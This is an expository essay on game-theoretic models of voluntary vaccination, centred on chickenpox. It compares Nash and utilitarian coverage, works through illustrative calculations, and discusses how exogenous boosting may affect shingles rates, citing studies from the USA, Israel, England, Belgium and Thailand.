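When nobody else vaccinates, this vaccine prevents childhood infections but hardly changes the risk of an adult one. Most recipients whose protection lapses catch the disease soon afterwards, as adults, when it is more severe. Below an efficacy of about 47%, the first person to vaccinate would increase their own expected harm from infection, even if the vaccine were free.

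The private benefit grows as others vaccinate, so zero coverage and full coverage can both be stable, with a tipping coverage between them.

In this model, the last vaccination cannot do net harm at a stable coverage above zero. All breakthrough infections happen in adults and are equally severe, so delaying them doesn't make them worse. Wider coverage only makes them rarer, which lowers V(p). Since L(p) must fall even faster at a stable coverage between 0% and 100%, both groups benefit. The previous example produced harm because protection lapsed while an infection was still mild.

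### An expensive vaccine and a cheap one

Chalub and colleagues compare a vaccine that costs 0.35 times as much as an adult infection with one that costs 0.01 times as much. Families first bear the whole cost.

If the expensive vaccine's efficacy is below about 76%, its private benefit stays below 0.35 at every level of coverage, so nobody vaccinates. Yet vaccinating everyone would reduce the total cost of infection whenever efficacy is above about 39%. Chalub and colleagues conclude that between these two efficacies, people refuse a vaccine that would benefit society.

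That conclusion depends on leaving families' own spending on the vaccine out of the social cost. If the social cost includes that spending, vaccinating everyone is better than vaccinating no one only when efficacy is above about 74%. The range in which people refuse a worthwhile vaccine then almost disappears.

Coverage of the expensive vaccine has two stable levels when efficacy is between about 76% and 88%. At 80% efficacy, for example, coverage falls to zero if it starts below roughly 45% and otherwise settles at about 87%. If efficacy slowly fell below 76%, perhaps because more children missed their second dose, coverage could drop from a high level to zero. Efficacy would then have to rise above 88% before families started vaccinating again.

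*Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs* reports the same hysteresis whether a leaky vaccine's effectiveness or its cost changes, even without age-dependent severity. When 2% of people on the grid permanently overestimated the vaccine's cost, coverage collapsed at less than half the cost it otherwise withstood.

The study cites whooping cough vaccination in England and Wales as a possible real case of hysteresis. Uptake was 30% in 1978 and did not reach 91% until 1992. Hysteresis would explain such a slow recovery, but so would parents regaining trust gradually.

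The cheap vaccine produces the opposite conflict. Between efficacies of about 35% and 39%, people may accept the vaccine although society would be better off without it. At 37%, the expected costs per person, in adult infections, are:

| Situation | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody vaccinates | 0.455 |
| Everyone vaccinates | 0.488 |
| One person declines while everyone else vaccinates | 0.514 |

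Everyone would be better off if all declined the vaccine together, but nobody gains by declining alone. This is the same coordination problem as with an overpriced perfect vaccine. Here it arises without any exaggerated fear of side effects, because the vaccine is nearly free and the loss comes from replacing childhood infections with adult ones. However, the problem occurs only in a narrow range of efficacies, and coverage reaches 100% only if it starts above about 83%, so a new vaccine this poor would not catch on by itself.

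In both cases Chalub and colleagues compare the social cost with that of no vaccination, not with the lowest possible cost. At 60% efficacy, for instance, 50% coverage passes their test because it lowers infection costs from 0.46 to 0.41 per person, but full coverage would lower them to 0.25. Coverage can therefore pass their test and still be far from the utilitarian level.

### Sharing the cost

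In Chalub and colleagues' example of a temporary subsidy, the expensive vaccine has an efficacy of 60%. At the starting coverage of 50%, the private benefit is 0.18, about half the vaccine cost of 0.35.

If society pays half, families pay 0.175 and the tipping coverage is about 47%, so coverage climbs to 100%. The private benefit there is 0.25, so society can then cut its share to about 30%, and families will continue to vaccinate at a cost of 0.245.

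The share of the cost that society must pay depends heavily on the starting coverage. From zero coverage, where the private benefit is only 0.11, society would have to pay more than two thirds of the cost to get vaccination started. Once coverage has reached its final level, even a small drop in society's share, to 0.28, would leave families bearing slightly more than the private benefit, and coverage would eventually fall to zero.

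In Chalub and colleagues' accounting, the final state costs society about 0.35 per person: 0.25 for infections and 0.10 for society's share of the vaccine's cost. Without vaccination, the cost is 0.46. If the families' share is included, the final state costs 0.60 per person, nearly a third more than no vaccination. With both shares included, full coverage at this efficacy is worthwhile only if the vaccine costs less than about 0.21.

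The right count depends on what the 0.35 consists of. Chalub and colleagues include imaginary vaccine risks in the vaccine cost. A planner has good reason to exclude harms that never happen from the total, but should include the money and time that families actually spend.

### Several equilibria without age-dependent severity

An imperfect vaccine can create a tipping coverage even if infection is equally severe at every age. The Bauch–Earn model has only one Nash coverage when the vaccine is perfect. In *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games*, Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2023) add a leaky vaccine to this model, meaning that vaccinated people catch the infection at a reduced rate throughout their lives.

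A leaky vaccine does little for someone who is exposed repeatedly, because one exposure will probably infect them eventually. When other people vaccinate, exposures become rarer, so the same partial protection is more likely to prevent infection for life. The private benefit of vaccination can therefore rise with coverage at first, then fall as the infection becomes rare.

The table applies their formulas to R0 = 8 and a vaccine that cuts the risk at each exposure by 90%.

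| Coverage | Lifetime risk, unvaccinated | Lifetime risk, vaccinated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 41.2% | 46.3 points |
| 41.7% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 50.0 points |
| 70.2% | 76.0% | 24.0% | 51.9 points |
| 83.3% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 50.0 points |

If a vaccination costs half as much as an infection, families vaccinate when it lowers the chance of infection by more than 50 percentage points. Coverage then falls to zero if it starts below 41.7% and settles at 83.3% if it starts above. With a perfect vaccine at the same cost, coverage would settle at 75% from any starting point.

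*Vaccination Programs for Endemic Infections* distinguishes a vaccine's theoretical protection from its observed effect, and the table also shows this difference. The vaccine always blocks 90% of the risk at each exposure, but it reduces the lifetime risk by only 53% when nobody else is vaccinated and by 75% when coverage is 83.3%. Parents who judge the vaccine by how many vaccinated people fall ill would think it more effective in a well-vaccinated population.

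Augsburger and colleagues found that a vaccine good enough to eliminate the infection can have several Nash coverages only if R0 is above about 2.62. For weaker vaccines, this can already happen above an R0 of 2, but only for a small range of costs and efficacies. In either case, efficacy must be below

1 − 1/(R0 − 1)².

For R0 = 8 this limit is 98%, so even a very good leaky vaccine can have a tipping coverage, but only within a narrow range of vaccine costs. At 90% efficacy, a vaccination must cost between about 46% and 52% as much as an infection. Below that range there is a single, high Nash coverage, and above it nobody vaccinates.

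The result also depends on how the vaccine fails. In this steady-state model, an all-or-nothing vaccine cannot produce several equilibria when severity is the same at every age, because its private benefit is e × L(p) and L(p) then always falls with coverage. Augsburger and colleagues expected this kind of vaccine to produce several equilibria too.

This model has two stable coverages, but the usual order of Nash and utilitarian coverage still holds. Wider coverage makes infection less likely for both vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and delaying an infection never makes it worse, so vaccination always benefits others. In the example, the average cost is 0.875 infections per person at zero coverage and 0.667 at 83.3%. The danger is that a new vaccine never gets past the tipping coverage, or that a scare pushes an established programme below it. Augsburger and colleagues suggest a mandate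 to keep coverage above that point.

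## The chickenpox model for the USA and Israel

Most models of voluntary vaccination predict that too few people will get vaccinated. In *Epidemiological game-theory dynamics of chickenpox vaccination in the USA and Israel* (2012, online in 2011), Liu, Kochin, Tekle and Galvani found that chickenpox can be an exception. Because the disease is more severe in adults, Nash coverage can exceed utilitarian coverage in both countries.

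The two countries had different vaccination programmes, vaccine and treatment costs, and coverage, so the reversal doesn't depend on one country's prices or policy. But both results come from the same model, so they are not independent confirmations.

The paper's abstract gives the direction of these results but no figures for costs or coverage. The numbers below come from an illustrative calculation with a similar structure and are not estimates for either country.

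### From infections to coverage

In Liu and colleagues' model, children enter the population at age one, either vaccinated or susceptible, and become adults at 20. Vaccinated people can have breakthrough infections. To find the Nash and utilitarian coverages with a model like this, researchers first calculate how common the infection is at each level of coverage, then add up the expected costs for vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

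The illustrative version uses an R0 of 8 and assumes that people live another 70 years on average after age one, with the same risk of death at every age. A childhood infection has a severity of 1 and an adult infection has a severity of 10. The vaccine is leaky and multiplies the risk of infection at each exposure by q. For two doses, q is 0.08 because studies that WHO cites found that they prevented 92% of cases.

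Let y be 70 times the force of infection, so that it equals the average number of exposures in a lifetime. An unvaccinated person's lifetime risk of infection is y/(1 + y), and a vaccinated person's is qy/(1 + qy). When the number of cases is steady, each case infects one other person, which links y to coverage, p:

R0 × [(1 − p)/(1 + y) + q × p/(1 + qy)] = 1.

The share of unvaccinated people's infections that happen in adulthood is exp(−19 × (1 + y)/70), because 19 years pass between entering the model and turning 20. For vaccinated people, qy replaces y. In the model, adults have 11% of all infections without vaccination, compared with the 7% recorded in the United States before the vaccine, so the example slightly overstates the initial harm to adults.

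The model also needs a value for the health loss from a breakthrough infection. *Review of cost effectiveness analyses of varicella vaccination* (2015) found that economic models usually set it at 20% to 50% of the loss from an ordinary case. The example uses 20% at every age. The table shows the results for a two-dose vaccine, with c covering both doses.

| Vaccine cost, c | Stable Nash coverage | Tipping coverage | Utilitarian coverage | Cost per head at Nash coverage | Cost per head at utilitarian coverage |
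|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | none | 95.1% | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0% or 93.5% | 17% | 95.1% | 1.77 or 1.53 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0% or 92.5% | 43% | 0% | 1.77 or 2.05 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0% or 88.0% | 75% | 0% | 1.77 or 3.11 | 1.77 |

When c is below about 1.28, ordinary free riding keeps Nash coverage just below the elimination threshold. When c is between about 1.28 and 3.18, zero coverage is also stable, and there are three Nash coverages, two stable and one unstable. Liu and colleagues' model can also have three Nash coverages. Nash coverage can exceed utilitarian coverage when c is between 1.86 and 3.18. Nobody vaccinates when c is above 3.18.

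Because the vaccine protects imperfectly, moving a population from zero coverage to the high Nash coverage can lower the total cost if c is between 1.28 and about 1.73. This could never happen with a perfect vaccine. A leaky vaccine protects better when exposures are rarer, so the lifetime risk of a breakthrough infection falls from 36% for the first person vaccinated to about 2% at 93.5% coverage. However, when c is 1.5, which is within this range, no family will choose to vaccinate first.

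### What a second dose changes

The next table compares three vaccines. One dose prevents 81% of cases according to WHO, so q is 0.19.

| Vaccine | Elimination threshold | Zero coverage is stable if c is above | Optimum is zero if c is above | High Nash coverage disappears if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dose, 81% effective | cannot be reached | 1.11 | 1.30 | 2.65 |
| Two doses, 92% effective | 95.1% | 1.28 | 1.86 | 3.18 |
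| Perfect | 87.5% | 1.77 | 2.03 | 3.35 |

With one dose, chickenpox keeps circulating even if everybody is vaccinated. The high Nash coverage is then 100%, and Nash coverage can exceed utilitarian coverage at any cost between 1.30 and 2.65. Two doses raise the highest cost at which vaccination is worthwhile for the population from 1.30 to 1.86. If the first dose costs 1.30, the second is therefore worthwhile only if it costs no more than 0.56.

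The severity of breakthrough infections matters most when a vaccine is new. If they are half as bad as ordinary infections instead of a fifth as bad, zero coverage with two doses becomes stable at any vaccine cost above 0.54. The optimum still switches to zero at a vaccine cost of 1.86, because there are no breakthrough infections at the elimination threshold. Parents who have heard that vaccinated children still catch chickenpox might therefore turn down a vaccine that would be well worth having if most people took it.

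### Two harms to other people

The two harms that Liu and colleagues name are later, more severe infections among unvaccinated people and more breakthrough infections among vaccinated people.

The illustrative calculation includes the harm to unvaccinated people, whose expected cost rises by half, from 1.77 to 2.65, as two-dose coverage rises from zero to 54%. This is because their lifetime risk of infection falls only from 87.5% to 80%, while the average cost of an infection rises from 2.03 to 3.32.

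The harm to vaccinated people is harder to explain. Wider coverage makes the virus rarer, which should reduce breakthrough infections, as it does in the illustrative calculation. One possibility is that contact with the virus renews a vaccinated person's immunity, much as it may renew immunity against shingles, so less contact could raise their risk.

Suppose that protection lasts 20 years from vaccination or from the last exposure. An exposure within that time renews protection without illness, while a later one causes a breakthrough infection. If exposures happen at random at a rate h per year, the chance that 20 years pass without one is exp(−20h). The yearly rate of breakthrough infection is therefore

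h × exp(−20h).

| Force of infection, h | Breakthrough infections per 1,000 vaccinated people per year |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13.5 |
| 0.05 | 18.4 |
| 0.02 | 13.4 |
| 0.01 | 8.2 |

Without vaccination, the force of infection is 0.10 when R0 is 8. Halving it raises the breakthrough rate by more than a third, because each exposure is then much more likely to come after protection has lapsed. The breakthrough rate falls below its starting level only when the virus becomes much rarer. Harm to vaccinated people is therefore most likely at intermediate coverage, as is harm to unvaccinated people.

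It also depends on protection wearing off. Relias Media's *Varicella Vaccine, Breakthrough Varicella, and Duration of Immunity* summarises a study by Chaves and colleagues (2007) of chickenpox in Antelope Valley, California, from 1995 to 2004. Of 11,356 people with chickenpox, 1,080 had a breakthrough infection. The yearly breakthrough rate rose from 1.6 per 1,000 vaccinated people in the first year after vaccination to 9.0 after five years.

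A rising yearly rate of breakthrough infection is better evidence of waning than a rising share of people who have ever had one. The rate could still rise without waning, because children are exposed to more infections once they start school. But Chaves and colleagues also found that among children aged 8 to 12, those vaccinated more than five years earlier were 2.6 times as likely to have moderate or severe disease as those vaccinated more recently, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.8). Starting school cannot explain that difference, because both groups were of school age.

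The study does not show whether contact with the virus renews protection. If contact does not renew it, and nothing else relevant changes as coverage rises, waning protection would lead to breakthrough infections but would not make them more likely as more people vaccinate.

In the model by Chalub and colleagues, contact with the virus does not renew protection. The model therefore includes the harm to unvaccinated people but not the rise in breakthrough infections that Liu and colleagues describe.

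### Subsidies for an expensive vaccine, information for a cheap one

To reach herd immunity against chickenpox, Liu and colleagues recommend subsidies or outside regulation if vaccination is expensive. If it is cheap, they consider it crucial to make people more aware of the vaccine and of the possible costs of catching chickenpox.

The advice about information makes sense if real parents know less than the families in the Nash model, who already know the costs and risks. Suppose c is 1 but parents think chickenpox is only half as bad as it is. They act as if c were 2, so a new vaccine stays at zero coverage. Once they learn how bad the disease is, coverage climbs to 94.2%, and the cost per head falls from 1.77 to 1.02.

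The same information would not persuade parents to accept a more expensive vaccine. If c is really 2, well-informed parents still decline it when nobody else vaccinates, because the private benefit is only 1.28. A subsidy of just over 0.72 would change their decision. Liu and colleagues' division between cheap and expensive vaccines therefore has a sound basis, at least for a vaccine that few people have taken.

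Informing people does not quite achieve herd immunity, however. At 94.2% coverage, about 2% of people still catch chickenpox in their lifetime, compared with 87.5% without a vaccine. Reaching the 95.1% needed for herd immunity would take a subsidy or a requirement even for the cheap vaccine, and would lower the cost per head only from 1.02 to 0.95.

For the expensive vaccine, the advice conflicts with the paper's main finding. If Nash coverage is above utilitarian coverage, a subsidy that raises coverage to the elimination threshold does not minimize total cost. With c = 2, vaccinating 95.1% of people costs 1.90 per head, about 7% more than leaving everyone unvaccinated. The subsidy does achieve herd immunity, which is the goal Liu and colleagues specify.

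A subsidy serves both goals when the vaccine cost c is between 1.28 and 1.86. At c = 1.5, a temporary subsidy of slightly more than 0.22 would start vaccination and could end once coverage had passed 17%. Coverage would then settle at 93.5%, where the cost per head is 14% lower than without vaccination. A permanent subsidy could raise coverage from there to the threshold.

There are also reasons to subsidise a vaccine at higher prices. The price may include a large profit for the manufacturer, which is a cost to the buyer but a gain to the seller. If families face a cost of 2 but making and giving the vaccine uses resources worth only 1, a planner who counts the seller's gain should compare 1, not 2, with the limit of 1.86. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of elimination to people who cannot have the vaccine and are at high risk from the disease, such as those with weak immune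 systems.

Regulation, such as requiring children to be vaccinated before starting school, can produce the same coverage as a subsidy. But it leaves the cost with families, so those who find vaccination unusually costly lose the most. It also doesn't make an expensive vaccine worthwhile for the population as a whole.

### Prices and lost work

The model's results depend on the cost of vaccination relative to the cost of illness, so general inflation since 2011 would not change them. A change in the number of doses, or in the vaccine's price relative to wages or medical costs, would change them. But uncertainty about the cost of illness may matter more than the age of the prices.

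In the models covered by *Review of cost effectiveness analyses of varicella vaccination*, carers miss between 0.27 and 8.8 days of work when a child has chickenpox. Suppose that vaccination costs a family the equivalent of two days' pay and that lost work is the only cost of illness. Vaccination then costs as much as 7.4 childhood infections at the low estimate of missed work and 0.23 at the high one. In the illustrative calculation, nobody would vaccinate at the low estimate, while nearly everybody would at the high one.

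The severity ratio is uncertain for the same reason. Estimates of the work an adult misses range from 2.6 to 26.1 days per case. Dividing the lowest adult figure by the lowest figure for carers gives a ratio of about 10, but dividing the highest by the highest gives only about 3. With a ratio of 3, the range of vaccine costs in which the order can reverse shrinks from 1.86–3.18 to 1.13–1.19, so the reversal would matter little in practice.

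Ratios based on hospital admissions or deaths are higher, but these outcomes are rare. How much they raise the overall ratio depends on the monetary value the analyst assigns to a day in hospital or a death. A model for two countries can use local wages and treatment costs, but these figures do not determine what that value should be.

### Only two age groups

A model with one group for ages 1 to 19 and another for adults treats a delay in infection from age 5 to age 17 as harmless. In the CDC handbook's figures, however, the fatality rate at ages 15 to 19 is six times the rate at ages 1 to 14. The two-group model therefore leaves out some of the harm from moderate delays, then adds all of it at age 20.

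The age chosen as the start of adulthood also affects the results. For the same disease, with a perfect vaccine and an adult infection costing 10, the expected infection cost per person without vaccination is 2.29 if adulthood begins after 15 years, as in the earlier example, but 1.77 if it begins after 19.

The model also leaves out infants, because children enter it at age one. Infants have more complications than older children and are too young for the vaccine, but vaccinating others protects them by lowering the force of infection. Even if this delays their infections into adulthood, they avoid infection during the dangerous months of infancy. Including infants would therefore add to the benefits of wide coverage.

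### Steady states and real programmes

Liu and colleagues compare long-run equilibria, but neither country's programme had run long enough to reach one. American children vaccinated at age one in 1995 did not turn 20 until around 2014, after the paper appeared. When it was published, nobody could check how often people vaccinated as toddlers would catch chickenpox as adults, or how ill they would be.

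Coverage in the two countries at the time was therefore a poor test of the model's Nash coverage. In Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball's model of a new free programme, coverage in the first years can be far above its later level. High American coverage could reflect such a temporary phase, a stable equilibrium or school requirements, and the coverage figure alone is not enough to distinguish them.

### Families who disagree about the costs

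Liu and colleagues assume that all families hold the same beliefs about the costs of infection and vaccination. In *Evolving public perceptions and stability in vaccine uptake*, Reluga, Bauch and Galvani let these beliefs vary. They found that self-interest can sometimes lead to universal vaccination, which earlier work had suggested was impossible in a game-theoretic model.

Disagreement about the cost of vaccination can also remove a population's low-coverage equilibrium. If every family puts the cost of two doses at 1.5, zero coverage is stable, because the private benefit there is 1.28. If half of families instead put the cost at 1 and the other half at 2, the average is unchanged, but the first half vaccinate at once, which takes coverage to 50%. The private benefit is then 2.19, so the others begin to vaccinate as well, and coverage climbs to 92.5%.

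Other kinds of disagreement make high coverage harder to reach. If one family in ten puts the cost above 3.18, those families will decline vaccination whatever the others do, and coverage can't exceed 90%. Elimination is then impossible without changing their minds or requiring them to vaccinate. A survey that reported only the average perceived cost would not distinguish these cases.

### Harms beyond chickenpox itself

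The two harms that Liu and colleagues name do not involve shingles. Chalub and colleagues point out that wide vaccination may make shingles more common among adults who have had chickenpox, because they have less contact with the virus. But vaccinated people should get less shingles, since the weakened virus in the vaccine is less likely to reactivate.

Even a small change in the number of shingles cases could outweigh the effects on chickenpox. Health economists measure illness in lost quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. In the models that the 2015 review covers, an uncomplicated case of chickenpox causes a loss of 0.0027 to 0.004 QALYs, and a severe case of shingles causes a loss of 0.201 to 0.52. One severe case of shingles therefore causes at least as great a loss as 50 uncomplicated cases of chickenpox.

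## Shingles and the count of who is harmed

Adults who have already had chickenpox do not affect a parent's decision about the vaccine, and L(p) does not include harm to them. Vaccination may still harm them, because if contact with infected children helps prevent shingles, each vaccination slightly reduces that protection.

### How the virus comes back

After chickenpox, the virus stays dormant in clusters of nerve cells called ganglia. In about 30% of people it reactivates later, usually after age 60, and causes shingles (herpes zoster), a painful rash on one part of the body. The most common complication is postherpetic neuralgia, pain that lasts more than three months after the rash begins.

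The British general practitioner Robert Edgar Hope-Simpson proposed this explanation in 1965, after following about 3,500 patients for 16 years and recording 192 cases of shingles. According to *Molecular Aspects of Varicella-Zoster Virus Latency*, Donald Gilden proved it 18 years later by finding the virus's DNA in human ganglia.

Hope-Simpson also tried to explain why shingles takes decades to appear. *Herpes Zoster Vaccines* describes his hypothesis that immunity holds the virus in check but declines over time, and that shingles follows once immunity falls below a critical level. Contact with someone who has chickenpox, called exogenous boosting, can restore immunity, and so can a brief reactivation of the virus that the immune system stops before it causes symptoms. These silent reactivations need no outside contact, so the more they contribute to immunity, the less protection people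 lose when chickenpox becomes rare. Hope-Simpson had no data to show that they occur, according to *Silent Reactivation of Varicella Zoster Virus in Pregnancy*.

### A cost to people outside the decision

In the earlier example, with a perfect vaccine, an R0 of 8, a severity ratio of 10 and a vaccine cost of 2, Nash coverage was 83.1% and utilitarian coverage was 87.5%. Suppose that each vaccination also reduces boosting and so causes extra shingles in older adults, with harm equal to one childhood case of chickenpox. Parents still compare L(p) with 2, so Nash coverage stays at 83.1%. The planner also counts the shingles, which raises the cost of each vaccination to 3.

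The highest vaccine cost at which vaccination is worthwhile falls from 2.62 to 1.62. At a cost of 2, utilitarian coverage therefore drops from 87.5% straight to zero, because no intermediate coverage is optimal in this example.

At the Nash coverage, families have an expected cost of 2.00, compared with 2.29 if nobody vaccinated. Older adults lose 0.83 for each child born, which is more than the 0.29 that families gain. Because the harm falls on older adults, families have no wish to decline the vaccine together, unlike in the earlier examples of too much vaccination with a perfect vaccine.

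Nash coverage stays the same only if families bear none of the harm. But the adults most exposed to a child's chickenpox are often the child's parents. If a case at home lowers a parent's risk of shingles by 30% for 20 years, and the risk is otherwise 4 per 1,000 per year, the parent avoids an average of 0.024 cases of shingles. On the figures for England and Wales below, an average case of shingles causes about 14 times as much health loss as an average case of chickenpox, so this protection is worth about a third of a case of chickenpox. The true value is probably lower, since shingles is milder at parents' ages than in old age. Parents who knew and cared about this effect would have slightly less reason to vaccinate.

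### Less shingles among vaccinated children

Vaccination also prevents shingles, since the vaccine virus seems to reactivate less often. MDedge reports a study of 6.37 million American children between 2003 and 2014, in which the shingles rate was 78% lower in vaccinated than in unvaccinated children.

This is part of the private benefit of vaccination, so it raises Nash coverage if parents take it into account. But most of the benefit is decades away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a case of shingles 65 years from now counts for only about 15% as much as a case today.

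Unvaccinated children benefit as well. *The impact of varicella vaccination on paediatric herpes zoster epidemiology* followed 924,124 Canadian children born between 1993 and 2018. The risk of shingles among unvaccinated children fell by 60% after the vaccination programme began, presumably because fewer of them caught chickenpox. Each vaccination therefore has two opposite external effects on shingles. It may cause some cases in people who already carry the virus, and it prevents some in people who would otherwise have caught it.

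By contrast, *The Association between Varicella Vaccination and Herpes Zoster in Children* found that recorded cases in Israel rose from 109 per 100,000 children a year in 2000–2007 to 355 in 2008–2021, after routine vaccination began. The largest increase was among those aged 12 to 18, many of whom were born before the programme. A loss of boosting could explain a rise in that group, but so could better recording. The later Israeli rate is nearly five times the American rate of 74 per 100,000, which suggests that the studies counted cases differently.

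### The model for England and Wales

Brisson and Edmunds (2003), in *Varicella vaccination in England and Wales*, estimated that the two countries had 651,000 cases of chickenpox and 189,000 cases of shingles a year. Together these caused a loss of about 18,000 QALYs, four fifths of it from shingles. Their model predicted that vaccinating infants would cause a net loss of 54,000 QALYs over 80 years.

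*Economic Evaluation of Vaccination Programmes* (Brisson, 2004) describes the work behind this result. In a survey of general practices, adults who lived with children had 25% less shingles than other adults of the same age. Brisson fitted these data with a model in which contact with chickenpox protects a person completely against shingles for a time, after which the person is fully at risk again. In the best fit, protection lasted 20 years on average (95% confidence interval 7 to 41). Adults living with children were exposed to the virus at a rate of 0.15 per year, and other adults at 0.07.

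If protection ends at a constant rate of 1/20, or 0.05, per year, the share of adults at risk of shingles at any time is

0.05/(0.05 + contact rate),

which is 25% for adults living with children and 42% for the rest. If all contact with the virus stopped, the share at risk in the second group would climb to 79% after 20 years.

The full model predicts a smaller rise in shingles, partly because some chickenpox remains. With 90% of infants vaccinated, shingles peaks at 39% above its pre-vaccination level 15 to 20 years after vaccination starts. It stays above the pre-vaccination level for about 40 years, then falls below it because the model assumes that successfully vaccinated people never get shingles.

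Whether the programme does good or harm depends on what the analyst counts. The table gives the model's results for infant vaccination over 80 years, with future effects discounted at 3% a year.

| Measure | Effect through chickenpox | Effect through shingles | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 22 | −444 | −422 |
| Life-years gained | 14,200 | −4,100 | 10,000 |
| QALYs gained | 80,200 | −134,600 | −54,400 |
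| Value based on what people would pay | £1,286 million | −£251 million | £1,035 million |

The programme prevents 83% of chickenpox cases but only 3% of chickenpox deaths, because it shifts infection to older ages. It causes more deaths than it prevents but still adds life-years, because it mainly saves children, while the deaths it causes are mainly among elderly people. Measured in QALYs, the programme does net harm, because QALYs include the long pain that can follow shingles.

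The last row comes from surveys in which Brisson asked people what they would pay to avoid each illness. Respondents offered more per QALY to avoid a short, mild illness than a long, severe one. A planner would recommend the vaccine based on these amounts but reject it based on QALYs.

The QALY result also depends on how long boosting lasts. If it lasts 7 years instead of 20, infant vaccination improves health and costs about £9,400 per QALY gained, well below the £20,000 that Brisson treats as acceptable. At 11 years, vaccination already causes a net loss of QALYs. A poor vaccine can even do better than a good one, because it leaves more chickenpox in circulation to boost adults' immunity to shingles.

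Vaccinating 11-year-olds who have not had chickenpox avoids most of the problem. Younger children still spread the virus, so exposure continues to boost adults' immunity and the age at infection hardly rises. Brisson estimated a gain of 7,600 QALYs at about £18,000 each, though this strategy prevents only 12% of chickenpox cases.

Later models of the same population reached different conclusions. In *Modeling the Impact of Exogenous Boosting and Universal Varicella Vaccination*, Sharomi, Xausa and colleagues (2022) predicted only a small rise in shingles, peaking after 22 years. Most of them worked for Merck, which makes a chickenpox vaccine. *Systematic review of economic evaluations of varicella vaccination programmes* contrasts the net loss estimated by Brisson and Edmunds with a 2020 analysis by Akpo and colleagues, in which childhood vaccination cost £5,665 per QALY gained.

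### A rise in shingles without boosting

A model for Thailand predicts more shingles for another reason. In *Identifying optimal vaccination scenarios to reduce varicella zoster virus transmission and reactivation*, Bakker, Eisenberg and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 years of vaccination in Thailand, which used neither the chickenpox nor the shingles vaccine. They assumed that the chickenpox vaccine protects against both diseases for 20 years, after which vaccinated people become susceptible to shingles. They left out exogenous boosting, which had not improved the fit of an earlier version of the model to Thai data.

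Chickenpox vaccine coverage above 35% then increased shingles if the shingles vaccine protected people for five years and reached no more than half of them. Intermediate chickenpox vaccine coverage gave the fewest shingles cases, whereas in the simple example the best coverage was all or nothing. This intermediate coverage is best only for reducing shingles cases. Bakker and colleagues did not model complications of chickenpox, but they warn that the age shift could make these more serious at such coverage.

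In this model, vaccinated people themselves may get shingles once their protection ends. If parents foresaw that harm, it would lower the private benefit of vaccination and so reduce Nash coverage. Boosting, by contrast, mainly affects people outside the family. Two models can therefore predict the same rise in shingles but imply different gaps between Nash and utilitarian coverage.

### Two accounts of boosting in Belgium

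*Comparative analysis of the impact of chickenpox and herpes zoster vaccination* (Wambua, Lang and colleagues, 2026) compared two accounts of boosting using the same Belgian data. In the temporary account, as in Brisson's model, contact gives full protection for a limited time. In the progressive account, each contact lowers the risk of shingles further, and the risk rises again with age and time since the last contact.

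The programme gives children two doses of chickenpox vaccine, with coverage of 95% for the first and 90% for the second. Shingles rises by at most 2.9% under temporary boosting, after 21 years, and by 78.7% under progressive boosting, after 46 years.

Wambua and colleagues then looked for the best strategy, assuming society is willing to pay €40,000 per QALY. The options were no vaccination, chickenpox vaccination alone, or chickenpox vaccination with a shingles vaccine at age 60, with or without a one-off campaign for people aged 61 to 85.

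| Period counted | Best strategy, temporary boosting | Best strategy, progressive boosting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | Chickenpox vaccine alone | No vaccination |
| 75 years | Chickenpox vaccine alone | No vaccination |
| 100 years | Chickenpox vaccine alone | Both vaccines, with the one-off campaign |

Under progressive boosting, chickenpox vaccination alone was worse than no vaccination over all three periods, however much society was willing to pay for a QALY.

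Wambua and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the boosting mechanism. But Brisson's model also used temporary boosting and predicted a rise of 39% instead of 2.9%, so other assumptions, such as how long protection lasts, must matter a great deal. One of the two Belgian models came from a team at Merck and the other from a team at the University of Antwerp, and they also differed in how they represented the vaccine's protection. Merck funded the study.

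### Does contact with chickenpox prevent shingles?

Forbes, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella*, tested the hypothesis using the British medical records of 9,604 adults who had had shingles and had lived with a child who had chickenpox. They compared each adult's risk of shingles in the years after the child's illness with their risk at other times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as sex or genes.

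After adjustment for age, season and calendar year, the risk of shingles was 33% lower in the first two years after the child's chickenpox and 27% lower after 10 to 20 years. Forbes and colleagues repeated the analysis for childhood gastroenteritis, which should have no effect on shingles. They found no clear reduction in risk, so the result for chickenpox is unlikely to be due merely to living with a sick child.

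Boosting therefore seems to give long-lasting but partial protection, whereas Brisson's model assumed complete protection. If 60% of adults had boosted immunity that lowered their risk by 30%, losing all of that immunity would raise the shingles rate by about 22%. If the immunity gave complete protection, losing it would raise the rate by up to 150%.

The study is less useful for choosing between the two accounts of boosting. A second exposure brought no clear extra protection, which is evidence against progressive boosting, but only 183 people had three or more exposures. Doctors' records also miss many mild cases of chickenpox. These gaps could make the boosting effect look too small, because some exposed people are counted as unexposed, or too large, because the recorded cases may be more severe and boost immunity more.

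Living with an infected child is also closer contact than most older people have. Wambua and colleagues cite a study of grandparents in which exposure to a grandchild with chickenpox boosted immunity in only 17% to 25%, and for less than a year. In *No Consistent Evidence of Decreased Exposure to Varicella-Zoster Virus Among Older Adults*, Carryn, Cheuvart and colleagues (2022) used immune measurements from a large international trial in people aged 50 and over, and did not consistently find less exposure in countries that vaccinate all children. If older adults already had little contact with infected children, they would lose little boosting when children are vaccinated.

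### American shingles rates before and after the vaccine

The United States has vaccinated children since 1995, so a large effect on adults should be visible there. The yearly shingles rate among Americans over 65 did rise by 39% between 1992 and 2010, from 10.0 to 13.9 per 1,000, according to figures from Hales and colleagues quoted in *Increasing incidence associated with herpes zoster infection in British Columbia, Canada*. The increase happens to match the peak in Brisson's model.

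But the rise began before the vaccine and did not speed up afterwards. It also occurred in states with low vaccine coverage, as *Impact of varicella vaccination on the epidemiology of herpes zoster* reports, and in countries such as the United Kingdom that did not vaccinate at the time. In Minnesota, shingles became more than four times as common between 1945 and 2007, and the trend did not change when vaccination started. Researchers do not know why shingles has become more common. The ageing population explains only part of the rise, because rates have also risen within age groups.

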